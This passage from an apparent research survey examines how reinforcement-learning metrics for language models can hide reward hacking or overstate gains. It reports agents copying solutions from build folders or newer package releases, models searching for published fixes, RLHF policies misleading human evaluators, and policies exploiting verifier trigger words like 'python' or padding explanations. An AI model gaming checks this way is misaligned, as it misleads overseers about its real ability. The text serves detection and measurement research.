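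Two other results look like noise. Abahana found repeated hacking on 38 of the 64 prompts and concluded that the problem was concentrated on particular prompts. But if 127 events fell on 64 prompts at random, about 38 prompts would have two or more. Abahana also trained a statistical model to predict which answers would show hacking at the next checkpoint, and it did much better than chance. Its strongest predictor was a high previous rating from the judge, and a low previous reward also predicted hacking. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, since an unusually high rating tends to fall next time and an unusually low reward tends to rise.

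The two scores moved in opposite directions 249 times and in the same direction 199 times. This is a weak sign of something besides noise, possibly that the reward model and the judge have somewhat conflicting preferences. Such a split would be unlikely for independent coin tosses (p ≈ 0.02), but the changes are not independent, because they involve the same prompts and neighbouring changes share a checkpoint.

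Some of the labelled answers got worse. One answer about tax software originally recommended real products and later recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". Its reward rose, while both of the study's judges lowered their ratings. A single answer cannot show whether training made such mistakes more common or the model just produced a bad sample.

A researcher could estimate how many hacking labels arise from noise by generating and scoring two batches of answers to the same prompts at the same checkpoint, then comparing them. Averaging more answers per prompt would also make real changes easier to see. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard deviation of the difference between two ratings is about 2.1 points, but it falls to about 0.53 when each rating is replaced by an average of 16.

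The researcher should then choose suspicious prompts using some of the answers and test those prompts on fresh answers, so that regression to the mean cannot create a decline. A real exploit should persist at later checkpoints and reappear in runs with different random seeds. Hacking should also be clearly more common than the opposite pattern. Abahana's data do not meet this condition, so the study does not establish that averages hid any gaming, although the arithmetic shows that they easily could.

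### A correct answer reached by a shortcut

A test of finished work does not measure how an agent produced it. In one of the training environments that *Maco-RL* describes, the model copied an existing implementation from a build folder instead of writing its own. When evaluated on a separate benchmark, FeatureBench, it took the required code from a parallel folder and then fixed the errors caused by moving it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that an agent installed a newer release of the package it was supposed to fix and copied the solution from there.

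The copied code works, so the exploit transfer f is 1 for any evaluation based only on the code. Shortcut heuristics, like those Alam and Rastogi found, can also produce correct answers without the intended method.

Luo and colleagues therefore examined the record of each run. A program first searched for signs of gaming, such as access to git history or to files used in grading. A language model then judged whether the agent had passed legitimately, and a second model challenged the verdict. Confirming a violation required evidence of a specific exploit, of intent, and of an actual or intended effect on the grade.

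To check the method, two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs as legitimate, unearned or deliberate violations. They agreed on 31, and the automated judges matched them on all 31. This is encouraging, but the comparison left out the eight runs on which the humans disagreed, which were probably the hardest.

Researchers also disagree about what separates ordinary work from cheating. *Arctic-SWE* counts any git command that reached later versions as cheating. *Coding or Cheating?* counts only more targeted searches, because it treats listing a project's whole history as normal engineering practice, even if that happens to reveal later versions. The two papers' cheating rates are therefore not directly comparable.

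### The exploit predates training

Developers mostly read a metric profile for changes since the start of training, so they can miss an exploit that the starting model already used and that training did not make more common.

A model can learn an exploit from a small amount of training data before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested eight models in a coding environment with a known loophole, and only two learned to use it during ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned models before reinforcement learning on about 15,600 examples, of which only 1.2%, or fewer than 200, demonstrated the exploit. All but one of the models with seven or eight billion parameters then learned to use the loophole. In this experiment, reinforcement learning amplified the planted behaviour, so a developer who measured the hacking rate would have seen it rise. If the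 rate had stayed constant, only its absolute level would have revealed the problem.

Such habits may be common in heavily trained models. *Coding or Cheating?* gave models difficult bugs in an environment with no later history and no internet access, and nearly every model still searched for the published fix. The paper argues that they learned this in earlier training environments that leaked the answer. This is plausible, especially because different models used similar sequences of commands. But records of finished models cannot rule out other explanations, such as a general tendency to search everywhere when stuck.

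The simplest precaution is to measure the exploit rate before the first training step. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that early experiments showed a tendency to hack, and that the team added training data to discourage it before reinforcement learning began.

### The human evaluators are misled too

Human judgement is often the final check on a learned reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and a policy then trains on the reward model's scores. A policy that learns to sound convincing might get undeserved high scores from both the reward model and the people who evaluate the result.

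*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a seven-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it once with a reward model made for this task and once with a general one based on chatbot users' preferences. In the second, another model of the same size wrote programs and earned reward for passing the two easiest tests.

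The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. Thirty-five evaluators with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, which they could consult. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

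| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than random guessing. Carelessness does not seem to explain this. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators in each setting made more errors than before. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. They also tended to be harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic.

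However, the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and most people could read only about a fifth of that within the three-minute limit. The results therefore apply to hurried evaluation, which is also common in practice.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a more serious problem in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025). They found that the training program had cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but not check it. The starting model already answered "B" 88.5% of the time, so this odd behaviour predated reinforcement learning.

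With the original set-up and the general reward, Chandna and colleagues reproduced the rise in reward and the slight fall in accuracy. They then switched to a newer model, asked it to reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose.

With the newer model and the text removed again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward increased. The missing text therefore explains why the policy could not learn the task, but not the whole decline in the original experiment. This contradicts the replication's summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing information.

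Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, retrain with the task-specific reward, or retrain the programming model. They found that the program had shortened about a third of the programming problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human supervision.

The original study still shows that people's approval of a model's answers rose even though the model had not become more accurate. In a metric profile, that rise would have looked like progress. But the replication greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this result, since a competent developer would normally let the policy read the text it has to answer questions about.

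### The evaluation leaves out the conditions in which gaming occurs

A policy may exploit a loophole only on certain tasks, so detecting it can depend on which tasks are tested. *Coding or Cheating?* found few attempts to recover the published fix on easy problems and more on hard ones. Agents typically tried to solve the problem honestly and started searching for the fix when they made no progress. A test with mostly easy problems would therefore underestimate how common the behaviour is.

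Luo and colleagues cite an audit of OpenAI's o3 model that found reward hacking in 30.4% of runs on the RE-Bench benchmark and 0.7% of runs on the HCAST benchmark. The rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because the model could see the scoring function there. At a rate of 0.7%, a developer who inspected 100 independent runs would have about an even chance of finding no hacking.

Sealed environments give a better estimate of how many tasks a policy can solve honestly, but a normal score there cannot show what the policy would do with access to a leak, as the two tests of the larger model in *Arctic-SWE* illustrate. Behavioural tests also have to account for the possibility that a policy might behave differently if it recognises a test.

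The following table lists an observation that would expose each kind of gaming.

| Why the metrics miss the gaming | Metric that stays clean | Observation that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluation shares the training flaw | Held-out score from the same judge or scoring program | A different method of grading the same outputs shows no improvement |
| Training and test environments share a loophole | Benchmark pass rate | The pass rate falls when developers close the loophole |
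| Gaming affects only a few prompts | Mean reward and mean independent score | Repeated samples show a lasting decline in quality on the same prompts |
| The score ignores how the policy reached a correct answer | Any score based only on the finished output | The record of the run shows the agent copying a solution |
| The exploit predates training | Change in any metric since the first step | The starting model already uses the exploit |
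| Human evaluators make the same mistakes as the reward | Human approval rate | Experts with enough time, or known answers, show no gain in correctness |
| The evaluation leaves out the relevant conditions | Every score from that evaluation | Hacking appears on harder tasks or when a leak is available |

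## Improvements that are neither gaming nor new ability

A policy whose metrics show no sign of gaming may still not have learned the task. Its test score can rise because training brings out remembered answers, favours a method the model already knew, or tidies the layout of its answers. Some reported gains exist only because researchers measured the starting model poorly or picked a checkpoint that happened to score well.

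### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, with several different rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, of which the model solved 49.4% before this training.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 point if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | it matches the true solution | 29.1 |
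| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | it matches a wrong answer the model often gives | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a final answer in a marked box | 13.8 |

The incorrect labels carry some information, since many are close to the true value and the policy must write a readable answer to match one. The random reward carries no information, and no output can influence a coin toss. The policy trained with this reward therefore gained 21.4 points without learning anything from the reward or gaming it.

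The effect depended on the model and the test. Random and incorrect rewards either did not change or lowered the scores of Llama and OLMo models. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, correct rewards were clearly better, and the other rewards changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

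A developer would find the random-reward run odd, because the training reward would stay near 0.5 while accuracy rose. In an ordinary run with correct rewards, the same process could raise both, and the metric profile would look like learning.

### Amplified habits

Shao and colleagues trace part of the gain to a behavior they call *code reasoning*. Before training, 65% of the model's answers contained Python code. The model couldn't run the code, so it predicted the output itself. It was right in 60.9% of answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training on random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the score to about 59.5%, which accounts for roughly 10 of the 21.4 points.

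A test without training supports this explanation. When the researchers forced every answer to begin "Let's solve this using Python", the untrained model's score rose to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the scores of Llama and OLMo models, which either never used code or used it badly.

Shao and colleagues propose that GRPO's clipping rule strengthens a model's habits even when rewards are random. GRPO can use the same batch of answers for several updates, and it tracks the ratio between each token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the answer. The rule clips this ratio, typically with a limit of 0.2.

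1. An answer with a positive advantage stops pushing a token up once the ratio passes 1.2. An answer with a negative advantage stops pushing it down once the ratio falls below 0.8.
2. Random rewards produce positive and negative advantages equally often, so between these limits the pushes cancel on average.
3. Above 1.2 only downward pushes remain, and below 0.8 only upward ones.
4. A token that started with a probability of 0.9 would need a probability of 1.08 to pass the upper limit, which is impossible. It can receive the extra upward pushes but never the extra downward ones, so common tokens tend to become more common.

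The evidence that this bias caused the gain is mixed. Without clipping, random rewards did not reliably improve performance, but those runs were so unstable that some improved by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that GRPO with random rewards raised the same model's performance with one random seed and lowered it with another. Performance stayed flat with two algorithms that follow the true gradient more closely. In a toy problem with two equally good options, GRPO increased the probability of whichever option was already more likely.

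The toy problem shows that the bias exists, but not that it is large enough to matter in a language model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, derived an upper bound on the bias and concluded that clipping lowers entropy but provides no meaningful learning signal. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues still explain the gains by clipping and add that such gains do not reflect a genuine improvement in capability.

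### Remembered test questions

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the gains mainly to *contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's earlier training data. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and had them complete the rest.

| Test and model | Rest of the problem reproduced exactly | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|
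| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025), Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The first row is very hard to explain without contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered more problems correctly from 60% of the text than it did from the full text in the experiments by Shao and colleagues, where it scored 49.4% before training. The two teams used different prompts, so the prompt that produced the lower score must have hidden much of what the model could do on this test.

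Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems to remove contamination. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of five or ten steps and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards improved it steadily, random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

But this experiment changed more than contamination. Long sums with decimal answers are a different task from competition problems, and the model may have had no useful habit for them that random rewards could amplify. The correct reward also gave partial credit for answers close to the true value, while the random reward was all or nothing. The results show that random rewards do not help everywhere, but not that contamination made the difference.

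### Existing strength on the task

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, looked for tasks that a model handles well but has not memorised. They measured a model's strength on a task by how often at least one of several attempts succeeded. Two parts of KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark designed to rely little on prior knowledge, met both conditions. The table compares percentage scores on one of them, Operation, with those on Logic, where both models were weak.

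| Model and task | Untrained | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Format rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Logic | 8.0 | 46.4 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Logic | 28.8 | 34.4 | 23.6 | 28.0 |

Neither model could complete any Operation question from a partial prompt, yet random rewards raised both models' scores. This is good evidence that contamination is not necessary for such gains. The evidence from Llama is weaker because the format reward helped almost as much as the random one, so the model may only have learned to format its answers correctly. For Qwen, random rewards added 16 points more than format rewards. Random-reward runs can vary a lot between seeds, so repeating the training runs would make this finding firmer.

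Chen and colleagues also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models and conclude that contamination alone cannot explain the gains. QwQ is a weak test of this because its developer also made the Qwen models, and most of the experiments used MATH-500. The Llama results are more informative, but they conflict with those of Shao and colleagues.

Gupta and Joshi reviewed the dispute in October 2026 and consider it open, because the studies differ in their models, prompts and clipping. *Probe with Participation Trophies*, from the same month, narrows the dispute by treating contamination as an account of where an improved answer comes from and training dynamics as an account of how its probability changes. The two explanations can then be partly compatible. Clipping or random drift may shift probabilities, and the score rises if the answers that become more common rest on memory,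 a useful habit or an existing skill. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports evidence from inside some models that memory plays this role.

Contamination probably contributed a great deal to the 21.4-point gain on MATH-500, given how much of the test the model could recite. The KOR-Bench results make it unlikely that contamination explains every gain from random rewards.

A developer can measure the effect without knowing its mechanism by repeating a run with the same recipe but random rewards. On MATH-500, training with correct rewards raised the score 7.7 points more than training with random ones. This difference is a better estimate than the full 29.1-point gain of how much the policy learned from the correct answers. It is still only an estimate, since the two kinds of gain may overlap. The random run also needs several seeds.

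Comparing a policy with a random-reward run does not remove the effect of contamination, because correct rewards can also bring out memorised answers. To remove it, a developer needs test questions written after the model's training data was collected. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues re-evaluated many published models under the same conditions. LIMR, a policy trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 10.0 points above its starting model on AIME 2024 but 0.9 points below it on AIME 2025. DeepScaleR, trained from a different model, gained about 8 points on both exams. A developer who looked only at AIME 2024 would have ranked LIMR's improvement above DeepScaleR's.

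### Answer format and weak baselines

A checker can reject a correct answer because it is in the wrong place or notation. According to Gupta and Joshi, changing only how a program extracts the answer can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. A policy that learns the expected format therefore gains points without getting better at mathematics.

The usual control is a *format-only baseline*, a second run that rewards layout and ignores correctness. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, this run achieved almost half the gain from rewarding correct answers, 13.8 of 29.1 points. But when they also withheld the reward from answers containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, so its gain must have come largely from code reasoning rather than better layout. A format-only run therefore measures everything a policy can gain from a format reward. To isolate the effect of layout,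 a developer can regrade the starting model's saved answers with a more tolerant checker or have people read them.

A low starting score can inflate a gain even more. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning in 2025, including *Spurious Rewards*. Most of the papers reported much lower scores for the untrained model than official figures and standardised evaluations did. In quite a few cases, the trained policy scored below the properly evaluated starting model.

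The following scores all come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500.

| Version and set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained, default prompt | 49.4% |
| Untrained, evaluated by Hochlehnert and colleagues | 64.3% |
| Untrained, answer forced to begin with Python | 64.4% |
| Untrained, irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt | about 69% |
| Trained on format rewards, default prompt | 63.2% |
| Trained on random rewards, default prompt | 70.8% |
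| Trained on correct rewards, default prompt | 78.5% |

In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao and colleagues, meaningless placeholder text raised the score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. This was nearly as large as the gain from training with random rewards, but it required no change to the model's weights. Wu and colleagues found that removing the chat template, the standard text placed around a question, greatly improved the untrained model. They concluded that much of its apparent gain from training was adaptation to the template.

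With a baseline of 64.3%, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, the gain from correct rewards shrinks from 29.1 to 14.2, and the format-trained policy scores slightly below the untrained model. This comparison is not fully fair either, because a better set-up might also raise the trained policies' scores. Some of the official Qwen figures that Chandak and colleagues used came from prompts with worked examples, which the papers' own tests did not always include.

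A fair comparison uses the best prompt and sampling settings found for each of the trained policy and the baseline, with the same limits on answer length and number of attempts. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns that many studies give the trained policy a larger budget than the baseline. It also describes *attempt inflation*, in which a policy starts answering questions it used to decline. If a model declined 20% of the questions on a four-option test and now guesses at them, its score rises by about 5 percentage points with no increase in knowledge. Recording correct, wrong and declined answers separately would reveal this.

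### Noise and selection

Many reasoning benchmarks are small. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated nine models with 20 random seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in the share of problems solved at the first attempt. Changing the sampling temperature shifted scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computers shifted them by up to 8.

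These variations are as large as many published gains. The developers of OpenRS, a set of small models trained with reinforcement learning, reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on several tests. But Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement over the starting model. They recommend at least ten evaluation seeds for small tests.

Averaging over evaluation seeds reduces the effect of luck in a model's individual attempts, but it does not make 30 questions representative of mathematics or show whether another training run would turn out the same. A claim about a training recipe also needs several training seeds. Oertell and colleagues, for example, got opposite results from two seeds.

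Choosing the best checkpoint adds a bias that points in one direction. Suppose a developer saves eight checkpoints that are all equally able, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and tests each once on 30 questions. The standard error of one score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 9.1 points.

The largest of eight independent, normally distributed errors is on average 1.42 standard errors above zero. With a standard error of 9.1 points, the best checkpoint should score about 1.42 × 9.1 ≈ 13 points too high. The developer would report 63% for a policy whose accuracy is 50%, and if the starting model was also at 50%, none of the improvement would be real. On a 500-question test, choosing the best of eight checkpoints would add only about 3 points.

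Checkpoints from one run tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so their errors are rarely independent. If the errors have correlation ρ, the expected bias is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if they were independent. When ρ = 0.5, it is still about 9 points.

More seeds reduce this bias, but only a separate set of questions removes it. In the example, the chosen checkpoint would average 50% on questions not used to choose it.

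### Old abilities used more reliably

A policy can improve by often solving problems it used to solve rarely. Researchers study this with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@256 of 99.4%. Training that raises its pass@1 to 80% would be very useful, but the model could already find the solution.

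Yue and colleagues started a debate in 2025 by arguing that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more likely to produce solutions they could already find. Their trained models did better than the starting models with one attempt per problem but worse with many. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that existing base models solve nearly all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024 with about 1,024 attempts per problem. They conclude that common training methods largely sharpen existing solutions. At the very least, these two tests contain almost no problems that could show a policy has learned to solve something its starting model never could.

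A falling pass@256 doesn't rule out new abilities, however, because a policy can gain some and lose others. In the made-up example below, the policy learns to solve problem D but stops solving B and C.

| Problem | Success per attempt before training | Success per attempt after training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 90% |
| B | 1% | 0% |
| C | 1% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 30% |
| Average pass@1 | 10.5% | 30% |
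| Average pass@256 | 71% | 50% |

Averages can hide losses as well as gains. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of three models that graded their own answers during training. The models' average pass@1 stayed level or rose, although they lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) makes a similar case against using average pass@256. It tracks problems that the starting model failed in all 256 attempts and reports that a non-trivial fraction became solvable during training, including on a held-out benchmark. Some of these successes could be luck. A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. Giving the starting model a second set of attempts would show how many of these problems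 it can solve without training.

A second experiment in the same paper provides stronger evidence. Training only on the questions the model had failed in all eight initial attempts raised pass@256 above the starting model's on both benchmarks. Training on questions it already solved more often could lower pass@256. The decline Yue and colleagues saw may therefore be partly due to continued training on easy questions, and need not be a limit of reinforcement learning.

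High values of k also inflate the starting model's score when answers are easy to guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing has a 64% chance of finding the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that flawed reasoning can reach a correct final answer, and that contamination can raise the starting model's score so far that real progress becomes hard to detect. Both problems make training appear to have added less than it did.

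Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves simple steps the model can already perform, and that this lets it build solutions it could not produce before. Suppose a problem needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. The model can already perform every step, but it solves the whole problem in only 0.08% of attempts. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 90%, the success rate rises to 12%.

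The generated arithmetic problems may be a real example. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B earned a higher reward than the untrained model's best of 16 attempts, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the model's existing skill at single steps. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) argues the opposite for arithmetic reasoning, finding that training changed the distribution of final outputs but not the model's internal representations of errors.

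To claim new abilities, a developer should give both models the same number of attempts on recent problems with answers that are hard to guess, and list the problems each one solves. People or a proof checker should also confirm that the model's reasoning on the newly solved problems is valid.

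## How the verifier's known errors change the reading of a profile

Two training runs can log the same reward even when one policy is far more capable than the other, because their verifiers make different errors. Developers can measure many of these errors before training by giving the verifier outputs whose correctness they already know. The results help them estimate accuracy from the reward and anticipate which loopholes the policy will find.

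### Errors that depend only on correctness

Let r* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct answers that it rejects. A wrong answer then earns ρ⁺ on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ⁻, so

expected reward = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)·r*.

Errors are *random* if their probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the constant ρ⁺ and leaves the learning signal multiplied by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. If J is positive, training still moves the policy toward correct answers, but more slowly. At J = 0 the reward carries no information, and below zero it favours wrong answers.

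Gupta and Joshi cite error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, so J was about 0.90. A language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so J was about 0.50. Suppose these errors were random and a run's reward rose from 45% to 60%. True accuracy would have risen from 50% to 67% with the rule-based checker and from 23% to 53% with the language model, nearly twice the gain for the same rise in reward.

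The formula also gives a test for errors that are not random. If true accuracy is c, reward minus accuracy is ρ⁺ − (ρ⁺ + ρ⁻)·c, which falls as c rises. If accuracy rises and this difference grows, at least one error rate must have changed during training.

Policies can tolerate many random errors. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a seven-billion-parameter model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 although the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without reversals. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though J was still 0.4. In another study, with a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. A noisy verifier can therefore make a run stall or fail without any gaming.

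### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Real verifiers usually err more on some kinds of answer than on others. If training makes the error-prone kinds more common, ρ⁺ rises and the reward can increase without any gain in accuracy. Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these exactly, so the researchers could add errors of their choice to the verifier and still track true accuracy. They trained two models for up to 500 steps and tested them on 500 new problems.

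| Error added to the verifier | Accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy, OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

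The verifier that accepted approximate answers was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all rollouts then earned full reward, so the policy had little left to learn from. The trigger word "Certainly" had a similar effect because the policy opened with it and then solved the problem much as before. When the trigger was "python", the policy wrote Python-like code that it could not run and made up the output. Training rewarded this habit until the policy could no longer do the arithmetic.

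Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to a trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would receive from a perfect verifier. It is positive if those answers tend to be better than answers without the trigger. The researchers then used three-word phrases as triggers and gave these four examples.

| Trigger phrase | Share of initial answers | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
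|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Both phrases with a positive value led to a plateau. "Reason step by" was common enough for training to reinforce, and the policy ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was rarer and disappeared as correct answers without it became more common, so the verifier's error did almost no harm.

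The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it would damage the policy. A verifier that allowed a tolerance on only one side of the true value accepted fewer wrong answers at first than one that allowed it on both sides, but it produced worse policies, apparently because it pushed them to overestimate or underestimate consistently. The damage also depended on the policy. An instruction-tuned model never wrote "python", so it learned normally from a verifier that had ruined the other two models.

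False rejections can also distort a reward curve. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, reward was almost zero until Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. A policy that learns to avoid wrong rejections can gain reward faster than accuracy, and a developer who only compares the two curves could mistake this for gaming.

### Leaky tests that inflate the reward

A policy can also collect reward from a verifier's exploitable errors without learning to exploit them more. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports the programming experiment mentioned earlier, in which weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points. The tests came from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 extra tests per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 problems, using either the original tests or the extra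 tests as the reward, with five random seeds for each.

After 400 steps, the policy trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher on held-out problems than the policy trained on the weak tests. The 90% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.74, so any average harm from the weak tests was probably small. The untrained model already made the kinds of mistake that the weak tests rewarded, and these did not become more common during training. Zhang concludes that training selected existing errors and did not teach new ones. Under the causal definition, the wrongly accepted programs still count as gaming, but most of the inflation in reward was present before training.

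A small audit predicted where the inflation would occur. For each problem, Zhang sampled 16 programs from the untrained model and measured what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests during training. On problems the audit marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

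The extra tests are also imperfect. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them and confirmed that about 48% were wrong (uncertainty range 36% to 61%). Most of the rest failed for reasons such as faulty tests or time limits. A developer who assumed every program that failed the extra tests was wrong would have counted about twice as many wrong programs as the audit confirmed.

### An experiment with an exactly computable reward

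*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an audit can predict how a verifier's errors will affect training. The task is to explain why an access-control policy, a list of rules, allowed or blocked a software agent's request. The decision depends on ten features, such as the user's role and whether the request contains credentials. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check them all and list every *minimal sufficient reason*. This is a set of features that fixes the decision whatever the other features are, but would not if any member were removed.

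The true reward compares the features cited in an explanation with these reasons. Precision, P, is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. Recall, R, is the share of a single reason that the explanation covers, taking whichever reason it covers best. The reward is

2PR / (P + R),

less penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

The researchers then built seven kinds of flawed verifier. An outcome-only verifier checks whether the explanation states the right decision but does not check the reasons. A sufficiency verifier checks whether the cited features determine the decision, so an explanation that cites every feature gets full marks. A recall-only verifier also does not penalize irrelevant features.

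In the audit, which did not involve the policy, each verifier scored prepared explanations of known quality. *Selection error* is the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half an error. A verifier is *optimistic* if it overrates explanations on average and *pessimistic* if it underrates them.

The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each verifier, while the exact program scored every rollout without influencing training. The true reward started at 0.731 and reached 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs that trained on it directly. The table shows one run for each of six flawed verifiers.

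| Training verifier | Selection error | Average bias | Final training reward | Final true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | Optimistic | 1.000 | 0.667 | Gamed by padding |
| Recall only | 0.193 | Optimistic | 1.000 | 0.692 | Gamed by padding |
| Outcome only | 0.453 | Optimistic | 1.000 | 0.714 | Starved of signal |
| Language model judge | 0.090 | Pessimistic | 1.000 | 0.865 | Harmless |
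| Outdated rules | 0.066 | Pessimistic | 0.619 | 0.875 | Harmless |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.192 | Pessimistic | 0.515 | 0.678 | Diluted |

Four of these runs ended with a perfect training reward, but their true rewards ranged from 0.667 to 0.865. The verifier with outdated rules gave a much lower reward to the best policy in the table. It misjudged the level of quality but usually ranked two explanations correctly, and GRPO-style training depends mainly on that ranking. With the outcome-only verifier, nearly every answer stated the right decision and earned the same reward, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no update.

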